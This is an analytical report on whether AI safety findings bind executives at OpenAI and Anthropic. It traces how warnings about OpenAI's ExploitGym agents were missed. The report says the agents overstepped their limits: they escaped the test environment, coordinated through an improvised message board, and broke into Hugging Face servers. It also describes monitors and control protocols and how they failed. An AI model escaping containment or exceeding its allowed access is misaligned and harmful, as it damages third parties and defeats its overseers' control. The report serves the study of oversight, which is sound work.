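# Making internal AI safety findings bind on executives who did not take part in the testing

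## How a safety finding reaches the people who decide

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before and after release. Researchers and engineers do most of this work. Senior executives decide whether to train a model further, run it inside the company or release it, and they often know about the tests only from a document or a meeting. So a company can have good evidence that a model is unsafe and still go ahead without acting on it.

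A *finding* is a result from testing or monitoring that bears on whether a model is safe to train, run or release. A *non-participating executive* has authority over whether to take those steps but took no part in producing the finding. A finding is *binding* if it changes what happens next unless a named person overrules it on the record. This is weaker than a veto because the executive can still go ahead despite the finding (an *override*), but must do so openly and cannot just ignore it.

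### What testing produces, and who receives it

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, staff run automated tests on every covered model before deployment. For each test, OpenAI decides beforehand what score would suggest that the model may have a dangerous capability, such as the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon. Slower studies, which can include laboratory trials and attacks by human experts, then check whether the scores reflect what the model can actually do. The remaining doubt is mostly about whether the tests understate the model's capabilities. OpenAI treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a capability as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways to do it.

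A *red team* is a group of people assigned to attack or misuse a system to show how it fails. It produces transcripts, a working attack and an account of how the testers got there. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the name to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which the red pieces stood for the enemy. Many of today's testers are outsiders. OpenAI reports in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that before launching GPT-4o in 2024 it worked with more than 100 external red teamers, who between them spoke 45 languages. Majumdar and colleagues criticise AI companies for mostly attacking what they have already built, whereas red teams originally questioned a plan's assumptions while an organisation was still deciding whether to approve it. If they are right, many findings turn up when an executive already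 has a launch date in mind.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the system OpenAI now uses to monitor the training and testing of its stronger models. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These search the model's actions and reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. If a breach of a critical security boundary looks likely, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

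In that arrangement, the people who receive the finding can act on it without first persuading an executive. But someone usually has to pass an evaluation score or a red team's transcript to a person with more authority, a step called *escalation*. The same is true of a warning from an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on its legal duties, lists all four as ways the company may learn of an incident.

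### Who advises and who decides

The formal route is in a company's *safety framework*, its published policy linking dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards and decisions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that their shared elements include conditions for halting development and an intention to set up internal and external oversight, but that they assign responsibilities differently.

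At OpenAI, staff compile the scores into a Capabilities Report and the planned protections into a Safeguards Report. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the protections too weak and recommend better ones, but OpenAI Leadership approves or rejects its recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. This process follows the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, which the company said in August 2026 it would revise. OpenAI was still applying that version on September 1, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to reach "Critical", the framework's highest level of cyber capability.

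*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, was leaving as the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president. The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Even if it does, the merger could affect safety findings, since the people who produce them may now answer to a manager who is also responsible for getting research done. The merger could also bring those people closer to the decisions, and no public information shows which effect it has had.

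Anthropic puts more of the process into one recurring document, the Risk Report. Under the July 8 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its own experts assess the risks and draft a report every three to six months, and colleagues comment on gaps and weak methods. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the report with those comments and decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will do. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors and whose members hold no financial stake in the company. If the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Trust must also approve the report. The Trust has been able to request an outside review since April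 2026, according to Anthropic's (2026) history of the policy.

Risk Reports do not accompany every release. When a model launches between reports, the Responsible Scaling Officer must still approve the decision. Anthropic also promises to publish a separate analysis if the new model is significantly more capable than the models whose risks it has already analysed publicly.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 made company councils, including an AGI Safety Council and a Responsibility and Safety Council, responsible for approving a response plan once a model had reached an alert threshold. Google has since revised the framework, and these responsibilities may be divided differently in late 2026.

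On paper, then, a finding at OpenAI or Anthropic changes hands at least twice before anyone with final authority sees it, and each time somebody shortens it. Anthropic guards against this by sharing the final, unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees. A tester among them can see what the chief executive read and object if it leaves out part of the finding. OpenAI lets employees request a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. This is a weaker check because the summary itself could leave out part of the finding.

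### Five points at which a finding can fail

In a hypothetical case, a red team finds that a coding model, when told to make a broken program pass its tests, deletes the audit log in 4 of 50 runs. This finding can fail to have any effect in five ways.

1. It does not arrive: the testers file it in their bug tracker the day after the launch summary went to the executive.
2. It arrives and the executive does not understand it: "log deletion, 8% of runs" reads like a storage fault.
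3. The executive understands it and does not believe it: the test looks contrived, and surely no customer would set the model up that way.
4. The executive believes it and other things outweigh it: a rival launches on Friday, so the model goes out on Thursday.
5. The executive accepts it and nobody acts: everyone in the meeting agrees to a fix, no one gets the job, and the model ships as it was.

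All five look the same from outside because the company releases an unchanged model in each case. However, a remedy for one does little for the others. A better-written memo would help the executive who mistook log deletion for a storage fault, but it would do nothing for the finding that sat in the bug tracker. Psychologists who study disbelief measure the *weight of advice*, which is how far a person moves towards an adviser's estimate after hearing it, as a share of the original gap between their estimates. A person can hear the advice clearly and still move only a third of the way.

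Only the executive who launches on Thursday has decided against the finding, and that decision may be right. The executive whose meeting agreed to a fix has decided in its favour, but if the problem remains, the failure is hard to notice because the minutes record that a fix was agreed. Majumdar and colleagues address this danger by asking companies to track each issue, rank it, repair it and check that the repair has not caused new problems. Without these steps, they write, red teaming becomes a performance. The process should produce a *verified fix*, a remedy that testers have tried again and shown to remove the problem.

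Written records are the main way to tell afterwards where a finding stopped. OpenAI has committed to documenting the reports that go to its Safety Advisory Group, along with the group's decision and reasoning. An investigator could use those records to tell whether a finding never reached the group or the group read and discounted it, but it would be harder to establish what the executives themselves thought.

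### Why an executive might not act

If an executive receives a safety finding and does nothing, there are at least three possible explanations. People who work on safety tend to quickly assume one of them.

The executive may lack what the testers learned by taking part. Somebody who has spent a week attacking a model knows how little effort the attack took, which variations also worked, and how the model behaved in the runs that nobody wrote up. A percentage on a slide conveys almost none of this. Taking part may also make people more committed to the conclusion they helped to reach (the *participation effect*), even when that conclusion is mistaken.

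If this explanation is right, bringing the executive into the testing should change the decision even when the launch date, the market and the written report stay the same. Comparing sound findings with findings that later proved wrong would show whether the change came from better knowledge or only from commitment. Better knowledge should make executives act more on the sound findings, while commitment alone would make them act more on both kinds.

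A less charitable reading is that the executive understands the finding and prefers to ship. Safety work takes money and time, and both are easy to see. OpenAI reports that its stricter research security brought great cost and delay, and estimates that monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models themselves use. Anthropic concedes in its policy that reducing risk can conflict with immediate commercial priorities. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, blamed the companies' speed for the security incidents of 2026, in which AI models under test broke into other firms' systems. Toner is not a neutral source, having resigned from the board after supporting an attempt to remove OpenAI's chief executive. The remark was also more about careless testing than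 about executives ignoring results, though the same pressure to move fast would act on both.

An executive who simply prefers to ship can explain the finding to the testers' satisfaction and still goes ahead. Such an executive's decisions will probably depend more on how disruptive a delay would be than on how strong the evidence is, so the same problem would be repaired if the launch were six months away but waived if it were six days away. Taking part in the testing would probably make little difference to these decisions, compared with the large effect of changing who may decide or the consequences an executive faces for overriding a finding.

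Or the executive may have good reason to disagree. Testers can be wrong, and even a correct finding is one of several facts the executive has to weigh. Majumdar and colleagues want more red teaming, but they note that the field has no agreed scope, structure or criteria for it, and they accept that organisations need not address every risk a red team identifies. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In February 2026 it wrote that ruling out that a model had reached one of its thresholds for automated AI research was becoming harder and called for more subjective assessments than it would like.

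But both admissions hurt the executive's case as much as they help it. A test that fails to draw out a model's full ability makes the model look safer than it is. An executive can cite weak evidence as a reason to doubt a dramatic transcript from an artificial set-up, but not as a reason to trust a reassuring score.

If an executive has good reason to dispute a safety finding, experts with no stake in the launch should agree with the executive after seeing the same material, and attempts to reproduce the finding should often fail. The executive should also be able to say in advance what further result would change the decision, and then change it if that result comes in. An executive who is using the dispute as an excuse will tend to ask for another test instead.

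The hardest cases to sort are those where the executive cites competitors. Anthropic sincerely argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones carry on, the careless ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. But someone who just wanted to ship would give the same reason. The difference shows in what a company does once the reason no longer applies. Anthropic has in effect agreed to this test, because its policy commits it to delay a highly capable model as long as necessary if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. A company that found a new argument for shipping in that position, instead of slowing down, would show that its concern about competition was insincere.

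Sometimes a finding does change the outcome. On August 7, 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, then still in development. It told Axios (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026) that it would expand its safety testing and pause internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements. Within weeks it had also halted, for a fortnight, one kind of training on its latest models intended for release. So executives do not always prefer to ship. We can't learn much more about the three explanations from this episode, because too many things happened at once. The framework already contained a *trigger*, a test result to which the company had attached a required action in advance. OpenAI's models had also just broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI names both the break-in and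 the Astra result as reasons for slowing down. The break-in alone would have given executives enough reason to be careful, even if they had learned nothing from the evaluations.

A cleaner comparison would randomly assign executives with authority over releases either to sit with the red team or to get only the written report, then track what each group decides about the same findings. It would be hard to run because few people at any company hold that authority and no two launches are alike. Most of the evidence on how people treat other people's findings comes from psychology, management research, medicine and aerospace, and it only partly applies to AI companies. Volunteers in psychology experiments don't face launch dates or competitors, and hospitals and space agencies have had decades to build their routines for reporting danger.

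## Tracing where a warning stopped: OpenAI from May to July 2026

OpenAI's accounts of how its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, contain enough dates for outsiders to trace several warnings through OpenAI. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models worked as *agents*, taking actions on a computer by themselves to finish a task. Between July 11 and July 13, some of them broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Nobody at OpenAI had asked for this, and the company did not learn of it until a week later, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack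 on Hugging Face* (2026).

Employees had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier, and two had complained to executives months earlier. These warnings went to different people, and there is no public evidence that most of them reached an executive, so they shouldn't be read as a single story in which executives who took no part in the testing dismissed the people who did.

### A procedure for tracing a lost warning

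An investigator can take each signal separately and answer five questions about it.

1. When did it happen, and when did somebody notice?
2. Who knew about it that day, and whom did they tell?
3. What did they think it meant? Only documents from before the bad outcome are good evidence here, because everyone who now remembers the signal also remembers how things ended.
4. Who had the authority to stop the activity, and was that person among those who knew?
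5. What would stopping have cost, as things looked on the day?

The answers usually point to one of the five failures described earlier. Comparing who knew with who had authority shows whether the signal arrived. What these people wrote at the time shows whether they misunderstood it, doubted it or gave something else more weight. A signal can also fail twice, when someone who misjudges it has no reason to pass it to a colleague who would have judged it better.

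The summary line of *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as seeing its models escaping in late May and letting the evaluation run. This combines two events a month apart. One team saw the unauthorised activity around May 26, and on-call staff advised on June 27 that an evaluation could continue. Combining them implies that OpenAI knew its models were escaping and chose to let them, when it is unclear from these events whether the people who gave the advice in June had ever heard about the activity in May. The title also goes further than OpenAI did. OpenAI wrote that early signals could have led to an earlier response, which might or might not have prevented the break-in.

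The dates can also change as an investigation goes on. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* relayed a Reuters timeline that put the first attempts to escape the test environment on July 9. OpenAI later found that agents had reached the internet without permission by May 26. An investigator who started from July 9 would have missed every warning in this case.

The table below puts the main events in order. It counts the days to July 11, when the intrusion at Hugging Face began.

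| Date (2026) | Days before the intrusion | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some months before July | Unknown | Two employees complain by email that monitoring during tests is inadequate | The two employees and the executives who replied |
| Around May 26 | 46 | An agent uses an unauthorised message board, and agents reach the internet without permission | One internal team |
| June 27 | 14 | Responders to a security alert trace it to an ExploitGym run that is using the message board | The responders and on-call staff |
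| July 5–6 | 6 to 5 | OpenAI repairs a shared software service after finding that an intruder had administrator control of it | The leaders in charge of incident response, who did not know about the message board |
| July 7 | 4 | Cybersecurity tests resume | Unknown |

### The emails to executives

The complaint about monitoring became public on September 29. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which reprints part of a New York Times article, reports that two employees told top executives they were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, either to gauge how advanced they were or to keep them secure. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the two employees, OpenAI added no security measures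 afterwards.

The executives replied to this warning, so it did reach them. They gave the release date as their reason, so it fits best among the warnings that other concerns outweighed. But that judgement rests on a few sentences of paraphrase. Executives who didn't believe the warning, because they thought the existing monitoring was good enough, might also have replied about the schedule. The full emails would probably settle the question, because an executive who accepts a concern tends to ask what a remedy would require or offer a date for one, while an executive who doubts it tends to ask for evidence.

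The Times saw the messages but did not publish them, and it did not name the employees, who had no permission to speak publicly. According to a longer Chinese summary of the article, 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), employees told the Times that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the everyday security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not deeply involved. Neither version identifies the executives who answered the emails.

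The employees were complaining that OpenAI lacked one of the means of producing findings, not reporting a finding themselves, and later events partly supported their complaint. OpenAI admitted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 26, 2026) that its monitors of models' written reasoning were not running on the evaluations that led to the break-in. It estimated that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic. When OpenAI reviewed the old runs, it tuned its monitors to catch the kinds of behaviour it already knew had occurred, and it is not clear how much of that tuning went into its current system.

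It is also unclear how closely the emails relate to the models that broke out. OpenAI attributes most of the intrusion to a research model that it never intended to release, so that model had no launch date to meet. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on sale. If the emails date from early spring, they may have been about older models. In that case, they would still show how executives weighed monitoring against speed, but not how they made decisions about the tests that went wrong.

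### What staff saw in May and June

By late May, agents working on separate tasks had begun leaving notes for each other in a shared software service. OpenAI calls this an improvised message board in its technical report on the incident, also dated August 26. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the board and cases of unauthorized internet access. OpenAI does not identify the team or anyone the team told.

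This observation did not reach the leaders of incident response, who still did not know about the message board in early July. The reason is less clear. The team may have reported it to somebody who did not pursue it, or may not have thought it worth reporting, in which case the first failure was that the team did not understand what it had seen. OpenAI's explanation leans towards the second possibility. The company writes that the behaviour of agents does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take specialists from several teams. An engineer could see an agent's notes in a software service as a bug, and a researcher could see them as cheating, a familiar problem that OpenAI describes as a constant effort to combat.

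Stopping in May would have had some downsides, but telling the security team would have taken one message. An investigator weighing the downsides of acting on a warning should consider these two responses separately. People often hesitate to escalate because they think they are asking for a shutdown, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests anyone asked for one in May.

The evidence was stronger a month later, on June 27, when a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the message board and moving through the network. So the responders had the main facts two weeks before the break-in. The on-call staff then advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run.

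Axios writes that the on-call staff "determined" this, but OpenAI writes only that they "advised" it. The first word means the staff made the decision, while the second leaves open that somebody else made it, perhaps after hearing only the advice. OpenAI has not said who decided. It now plans to make clear who can pause a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that this was not fully clear in June.

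The most likely failure on June 27 is that the on-call staff did not understand what the facts implied. Agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, so a responder who sees them attacking something during the test might reasonably think the test is working. The warning sign was that the agents were attacking OpenAI's own network and cooperating when they were supposed to work alone. Brockman has since written that OpenAI underestimated what its models could do in real cyberattacks, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. That fits a failure of understanding, although he was describing the company in hindsight, not what the on-call staff thought at the time.

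The on-call staff may instead have understood the danger well enough and decided that it did not justify interrupting the run. Stopping would have meant losing one run of one test. The test was expensive because OpenAI let some of the agents reason for far longer than its products allow, but the company could have repeated it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. Without that reasoning, nobody outside the company can tell whether the staff misunderstood the danger or deliberately let the run continue.

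The events of July 19 give limited evidence of whether responders could have stopped the tests in June. The monitoring tool raised another alert, and responders again traced it to ExploitGym. This time they began shutting down the runs about five and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI had not yet connected the alert with Hugging Face, so the responders were not acting on knowledge that another company had been harmed. They did have worse evidence than in June, because the agents had by then taken administrator control of part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. Still, the responders were able to stop the test on July 19. If they already had that power on June 27, they lacked a reason to use it, and giving them more authority would have done little good.

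### What the leaders did not know in July

On July 4 the agents' heavy use of the shared software service knocked it offline. Responders looked into the outage the next day and found that an intruder had gained administrator control of the service. The leaders in charge of incident response acted on this finding. OpenAI took the service offline, removed the access the agents had been using, blocked the weakness it had found, and reported it to the software's maker. On July 7 OpenAI restarted the cybersecurity tests. By July 8 agents were on the internet again and had set up a new message board.

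OpenAI writes that the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' messages "were not apparent" to these leaders on July 5 and 6. They used their authority to address what they saw as a compromised piece of software. They did not yet know about the larger problem, which was that agents in supposedly separate tests were working together.

The gap between June 27 and July 5 is in some ways worse than the gap between May and July. An internal team in a research company might not know whom to tell about an odd agent, but the people who investigated on June 27 were already responding to a security alert. They had identified the message board eight days before the leaders of incident response took up the outage, and OpenAI does not explain why the information did not reach those leaders. Perhaps the responders closed the June alert as harmless, so nobody looking into the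 outage had reason to reopen it.

Waiting would have been easier on July 6 than at any earlier time because the tests had already stopped. OpenAI would only have had to leave them off while somebody searched recent alerts for the same service. That search should have found the June 27 alert, and asking around the company might have led to the team from May. OpenAI could have done all this without predicting an attack on Hugging Face.

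### Would taking part have helped?

The four points failed in different ways. An executive's answer about release dates outweighed the complaint about monitoring. The May observation did not arrive. On June 27, the staff closest to the evidence probably did not understand what it implied. In July, what others had seen did not reach the leaders who were repairing the damage. The claim that executives were unmoved because they had taken no part in the testing requires evidence that an executive received the warning and set it aside, and only the emails provide that evidence.

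Even the emails fit the claim only loosely. The executives gave a commercial reason, and a week with the testers would not have moved the release date, though it might have changed how much risk they would accept to meet it. Executives who had watched these agents at work might also have paid for monitoring at once, and a two-line summary of the exchange is not enough to rule that out. But June 27 is evidence against relying on first-hand experience alone. The responders had traced the activity themselves and knew more about it than any executive would have learned from a visit, and the advice was still to let the run continue.

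The July leaders would have known about the message board if they had been with the team in May or had read a short note about it. Asking executives to take part makes sense when a written account would leave out something important, but in July there seems to have been no written account.

The Times article, as 凤凰网 retells it, also describes a different kind of failure involving Stuckey. In July, researchers at the security firm Hacktron said they had found a way into OpenAI's systems with the help of an Anthropic model and had told OpenAI about it. OpenAI at first questioned their methods, and Stuckey posted a scornful message about the lengths they had gone to. Stuckey later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. This is closer than anything in May or June to an executive discounting a finding because other people produced it, but irritation at being hacked would explain it just as well.

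In September another group, the Objective-See Foundation, reported a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's private conversations, but the report stalled in OpenAI's bug bounty programme. Patrick Wardle, an analyst at the foundation, then contacted Stuckey and some friends at OpenAI directly. They responded promptly and the report went to the right engineers. Stuckey had taken no part in discovering this flaw either, and the delay ended once the report reached someone who could act on it.

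One possible link between the emails and the later warnings deserves more attention than who took part. Better monitoring might have sent the evidence about the message board straight to the people whose job was to stop such things, whether or not a team decided to mention it. If so, the executives' choice about monitoring months earlier helped keep the warnings from arriving in May and July. This is the most serious charge against them that the public evidence allows, but it is a conjecture, because nobody outside OpenAI and the Times knows what monitoring the employees asked for or whether it would have covered the research models.

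### OpenAI's reply, and the problem of hindsight

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Times that the company was committed to security and took every report or concern seriously, and pointed to its internal channels for raising security problems. Pusateri said the company was improving its practices as its models became more capable, but recognised that it had to move faster and had already slowed some of its development. In 凤凰网's account of the reply, Pusateri does not deny that the exchange with the two employees took place. Internal channels are also a weak answer to this complaint, because the employees had already reached top executives.

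OpenAI had conceded more in its post of August 26, where it named weaknesses in how it had responded to and escalated early warning signs as one contributor to the incident. It also wrote that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report it published the same day has the same sentence with "could" in place of "should", which means only that an earlier response was possible. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who may stop a run, and says it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response.

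Both sentences begin with an acknowledgement of hindsight, and OpenAI is entitled to some allowance for it. The team that saw the events of May 26 did not know what would happen on July 11. It may have seen many agents misbehave that spring, nearly all of them without consequence. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts it received or how many proved harmless, so outsiders cannot tell whether the advice of June 27 was careless or an ordinary judgement that turned out badly.

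A little arithmetic shows why the count matters. Suppose that *n* alerts like the one on June 27 occur for every one that comes before a serious intrusion. Stopping a run costs *c*, an intrusion costs *h*, and *q* is the chance that stopping would actually lead people to discover and prevent the intrusion. A policy of stopping at every such alert is worthwhile if

*n* × *c* < *q* × *h*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a stop takes up 5 days of one person's work and an intrusion takes up 5,000. If stopping always prevented the intrusion, stopping at every alert would save work as long as there were fewer than 1,000 alerts per intrusion. But OpenAI interrupted its tests on July 5 and 6, and the agents were back on the internet soon after it resumed them. If a stop works only one time in five, the limit falls to 200 alerts. A company that sees 50 alerts per intrusion should then stop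 every time, while one that sees 2,000 needs a better way to tell which alerts are serious.

The sizes of *h* and *c* are easier to judge. Besides the two-week training pause already mentioned, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model most responsible for the break-in. Its largest planned run of the kind of training it had paused was still on hold in late August. Interrupting one evaluation in June would almost certainly have been far less disruptive. So *h* is large compared with *c*, which favours stopping even when most alerts are false, though OpenAI should still count them.

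Outsiders have had little opportunity to check OpenAI's account of May and June. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI asked the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research to study the incident, but only the events from July 7 to July 13. Their 91-page analysis therefore begins after all four warnings. Forlini also reports that OpenAI has dismissed safety staff who were involved in investigating the break-in.

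More evidence may come from the courts or state governments. In August Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena about the incident, and attorneys general in other states asked the company to preserve its documents, according to Axios. The most useful document would be whatever the on-call staff wrote on June 27. A note that the agents were only doing what the test asked of them would show that the staff did not understand what they had found. If they instead wrote that stopping would delay the results, they understood the finding and put the schedule first.

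## Agreeing before the test what each result will trigger

The staff who advised on June 27 that OpenAI's evaluation could continue had to decide while it was running. OpenAI has since written clearer rules, which should leave them less to decide on the spot next time. A trigger similarly reduces what people have to decide once test results arrive. Before the test, the testers and the executive agree what result would count as a failure and what the company will do if it occurs.

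### Why a late finding is expensive

If a red team discovers in the second month of a project that a coding agent can edit its own audit log, engineers can change a design that exists mostly on paper. If the team discovers it a week before launch, engineers have to rebuild and retest a finished product, and somebody has to tell customers about the delay. The later evidence is just as strong, but the executive has far more reason to look for faults in it.

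For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who had tested generative AI or worked closely with testers. Eleven described testing that began only after the software had been built, and four described testing just before public release. One tester at an outside contractor recalled that by the fifth day his boss was hinting that they should let the *blue team* (the people defending the system) win, to save trouble later.

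Another contractor's team tested a weather prediction product. The testers made it produce false disaster warnings, and at first the leaders thought these might help promote the product on social media. But the testers could also get into the underlying system and pause its weather sensors, and the defenders could not fix this because the weakness was in the architecture. When this became clear, the leaders were furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

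These are the memories of a small group, more than half of whom had done red teaming for less than a year. Many worked on products such as shopping apps and social media, which have little to do with the dangerous capabilities that safety frameworks cover. Executives at OpenAI or Anthropic also have their companies' published commitments to consider, which these managers probably did not. But late changes are expensive at any software company, and retraining a large model would cost far more than rebuilding a weather app.

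Ren and colleagues recommend red teaming throughout development, before a company has spent so much money on a design. This would make many findings easier to accept. Some abilities appear only late in training, so some findings will always come late, and for those it helps to have agreed on the response beforehand. An executive who does not yet know the result can consider what evidence ought to stop a launch without also judging whether to stop the current one.

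Once a result meets the agreed trigger, an executive who wants to continue must also explain why on the record, whereas without a trigger the testers would have to persuade the executive to stop. No AI company has published a test of whether this makes executives act on more findings, so the case for it rests on this reasoning and a handful of public examples.

### From threshold to decision

A complete trigger has four parts. The rule for the highest level of cyber capability in OpenAI's April 2025 framework illustrates each one.

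1. **A capability threshold**, which describes what a model would have to be able to do. A model is Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.
2. **A test**, which stands in for the threshold. OpenAI uses the automated evaluations described earlier, whose warning scores it sets in advance.
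3. **A required action.** OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.
4. **A named decider.** This is the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates.

Each step still leaves a good deal to judgement. OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed the threshold by weighing the scores with all the other evidence, including how sound the tests were. The required action is also loose, because a company can *specify* safeguards on paper long before it builds them. A separate passage closes most of this gap by requiring safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, but OpenAI doesn't quantify "sufficiently". It also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, which is when the rule would first apply.

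### Choosing the number

Even a precise trigger can be much weaker than it sounds. Suppose the company testing the coding model from the earlier example agrees to hold the release if the model deletes the audit log in two or more of 40 runs. Two in 40 is 5%, so an executive might assume that the rule will stop a model that fails 5% of the time. It will do so only about 60% of the time. If each run has a 5% chance of failure and the runs are independent, then

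P(no failures) = 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.129

P(exactly one failure) = 40 × 0.05 × 0.95³⁹ ≈ 0.271

P(two or more failures) ≈ 1 − 0.129 − 0.271 = 0.60.

In the other 40% of cases the company releases the model, and everyone believes it passed.

To choose a better rule, the testers and the executive need to agree on two failure rates, one they definitely want to catch and one they would accept. The table uses 5% and 1%.

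| Hold the release after | Chance of holding a model that fails 5% of the time | Chance of holding a model that fails 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more failures in 40 runs | 60% | 6% |
| 1 or more failures in 40 runs | 87% | 33% |
| 1 or more failures in 59 runs | 95% | 45% |
| 5 or more failures in 200 runs | 97% | 5% |

Making the rule stricter without adding runs catches more bad models, but it also holds back a third of the acceptable ones. An executive who has seen several false alarms will be less inclined to respect the next alarm. A rule of five failures in 200 runs is better at both catching bad models and passing acceptable ones. It needs five times as many runs, but for an automated test of a coding model, that is usually a small expense compared with a delayed launch.

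The agreement should also say that every run counts toward the result. If the team may run the original 40-run test three times and report the best result, a model that fails 5% of the time has a 1 − 0.60³, or about 78%, chance of passing at least once. Running a single prompt 200 times gives weaker evidence than running 200 different tasks, because the repeated runs may all succeed or fail for the same reason.

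Counting failures in tests is a poor way to measure the risk of rare disasters. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 runs, testers would need about 30,000 runs with no failures. This is one reason to base some triggers on what a model can do, as the safety frameworks do, and not only on how often it misbehaves.

### Anthropic's activation and its revision

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). These are meant to stop people from using a model to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to stop thieves from copying the model. Anthropic had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 had reached the capability threshold at which its policy required these safeguards, but the policy also required them for any model that Anthropic had not yet shown to be far enough below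 that threshold.

Anthropic presented the activation as a precaution that its policy allowed. By its own summary of the rule, the policy seems to have required it, since the company could not show that the model was far enough below the threshold. Either way, nobody had to win an argument about an ambiguous test. Executives can also obey a trigger much more easily when the required action is nearly complete, and the safeguards were largely ready. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic began work on them although its previous model did not need them, because it expected that later models might.

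Eight days before the activation, Anthropic changed a footnote in its policy to narrow the ASL-3 security standard. The policy had explicitly excluded only theft by highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders, and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic calls this a minor revision, and it may have been sensible, because few companies could stop a skilled employee from stealing. But Anthropic had made the standard easier just before meeting it. One reader of the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* wondered whether treating the model *as if* it had reached the threshold, without declaring that it had, let Anthropic change an earlier commitment without technically breaking it.

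In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The old one had defined the safeguards that each level of capability would require and committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not keep up, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. One of Anthropic's reasons for the change was that its thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so those tests could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

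Another reason was that the higher levels might require more than a single company could do alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described the strongest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported.

Anthropic replaced many of the old requirements with the Risk Reports described earlier and with public goals. It calls the goals nonbinding and will grade its own progress on them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that the company has basically given up on hard commitments in favour of arguments it finds reasonable, though he would rather it admit this openly than silently break the commitments later.

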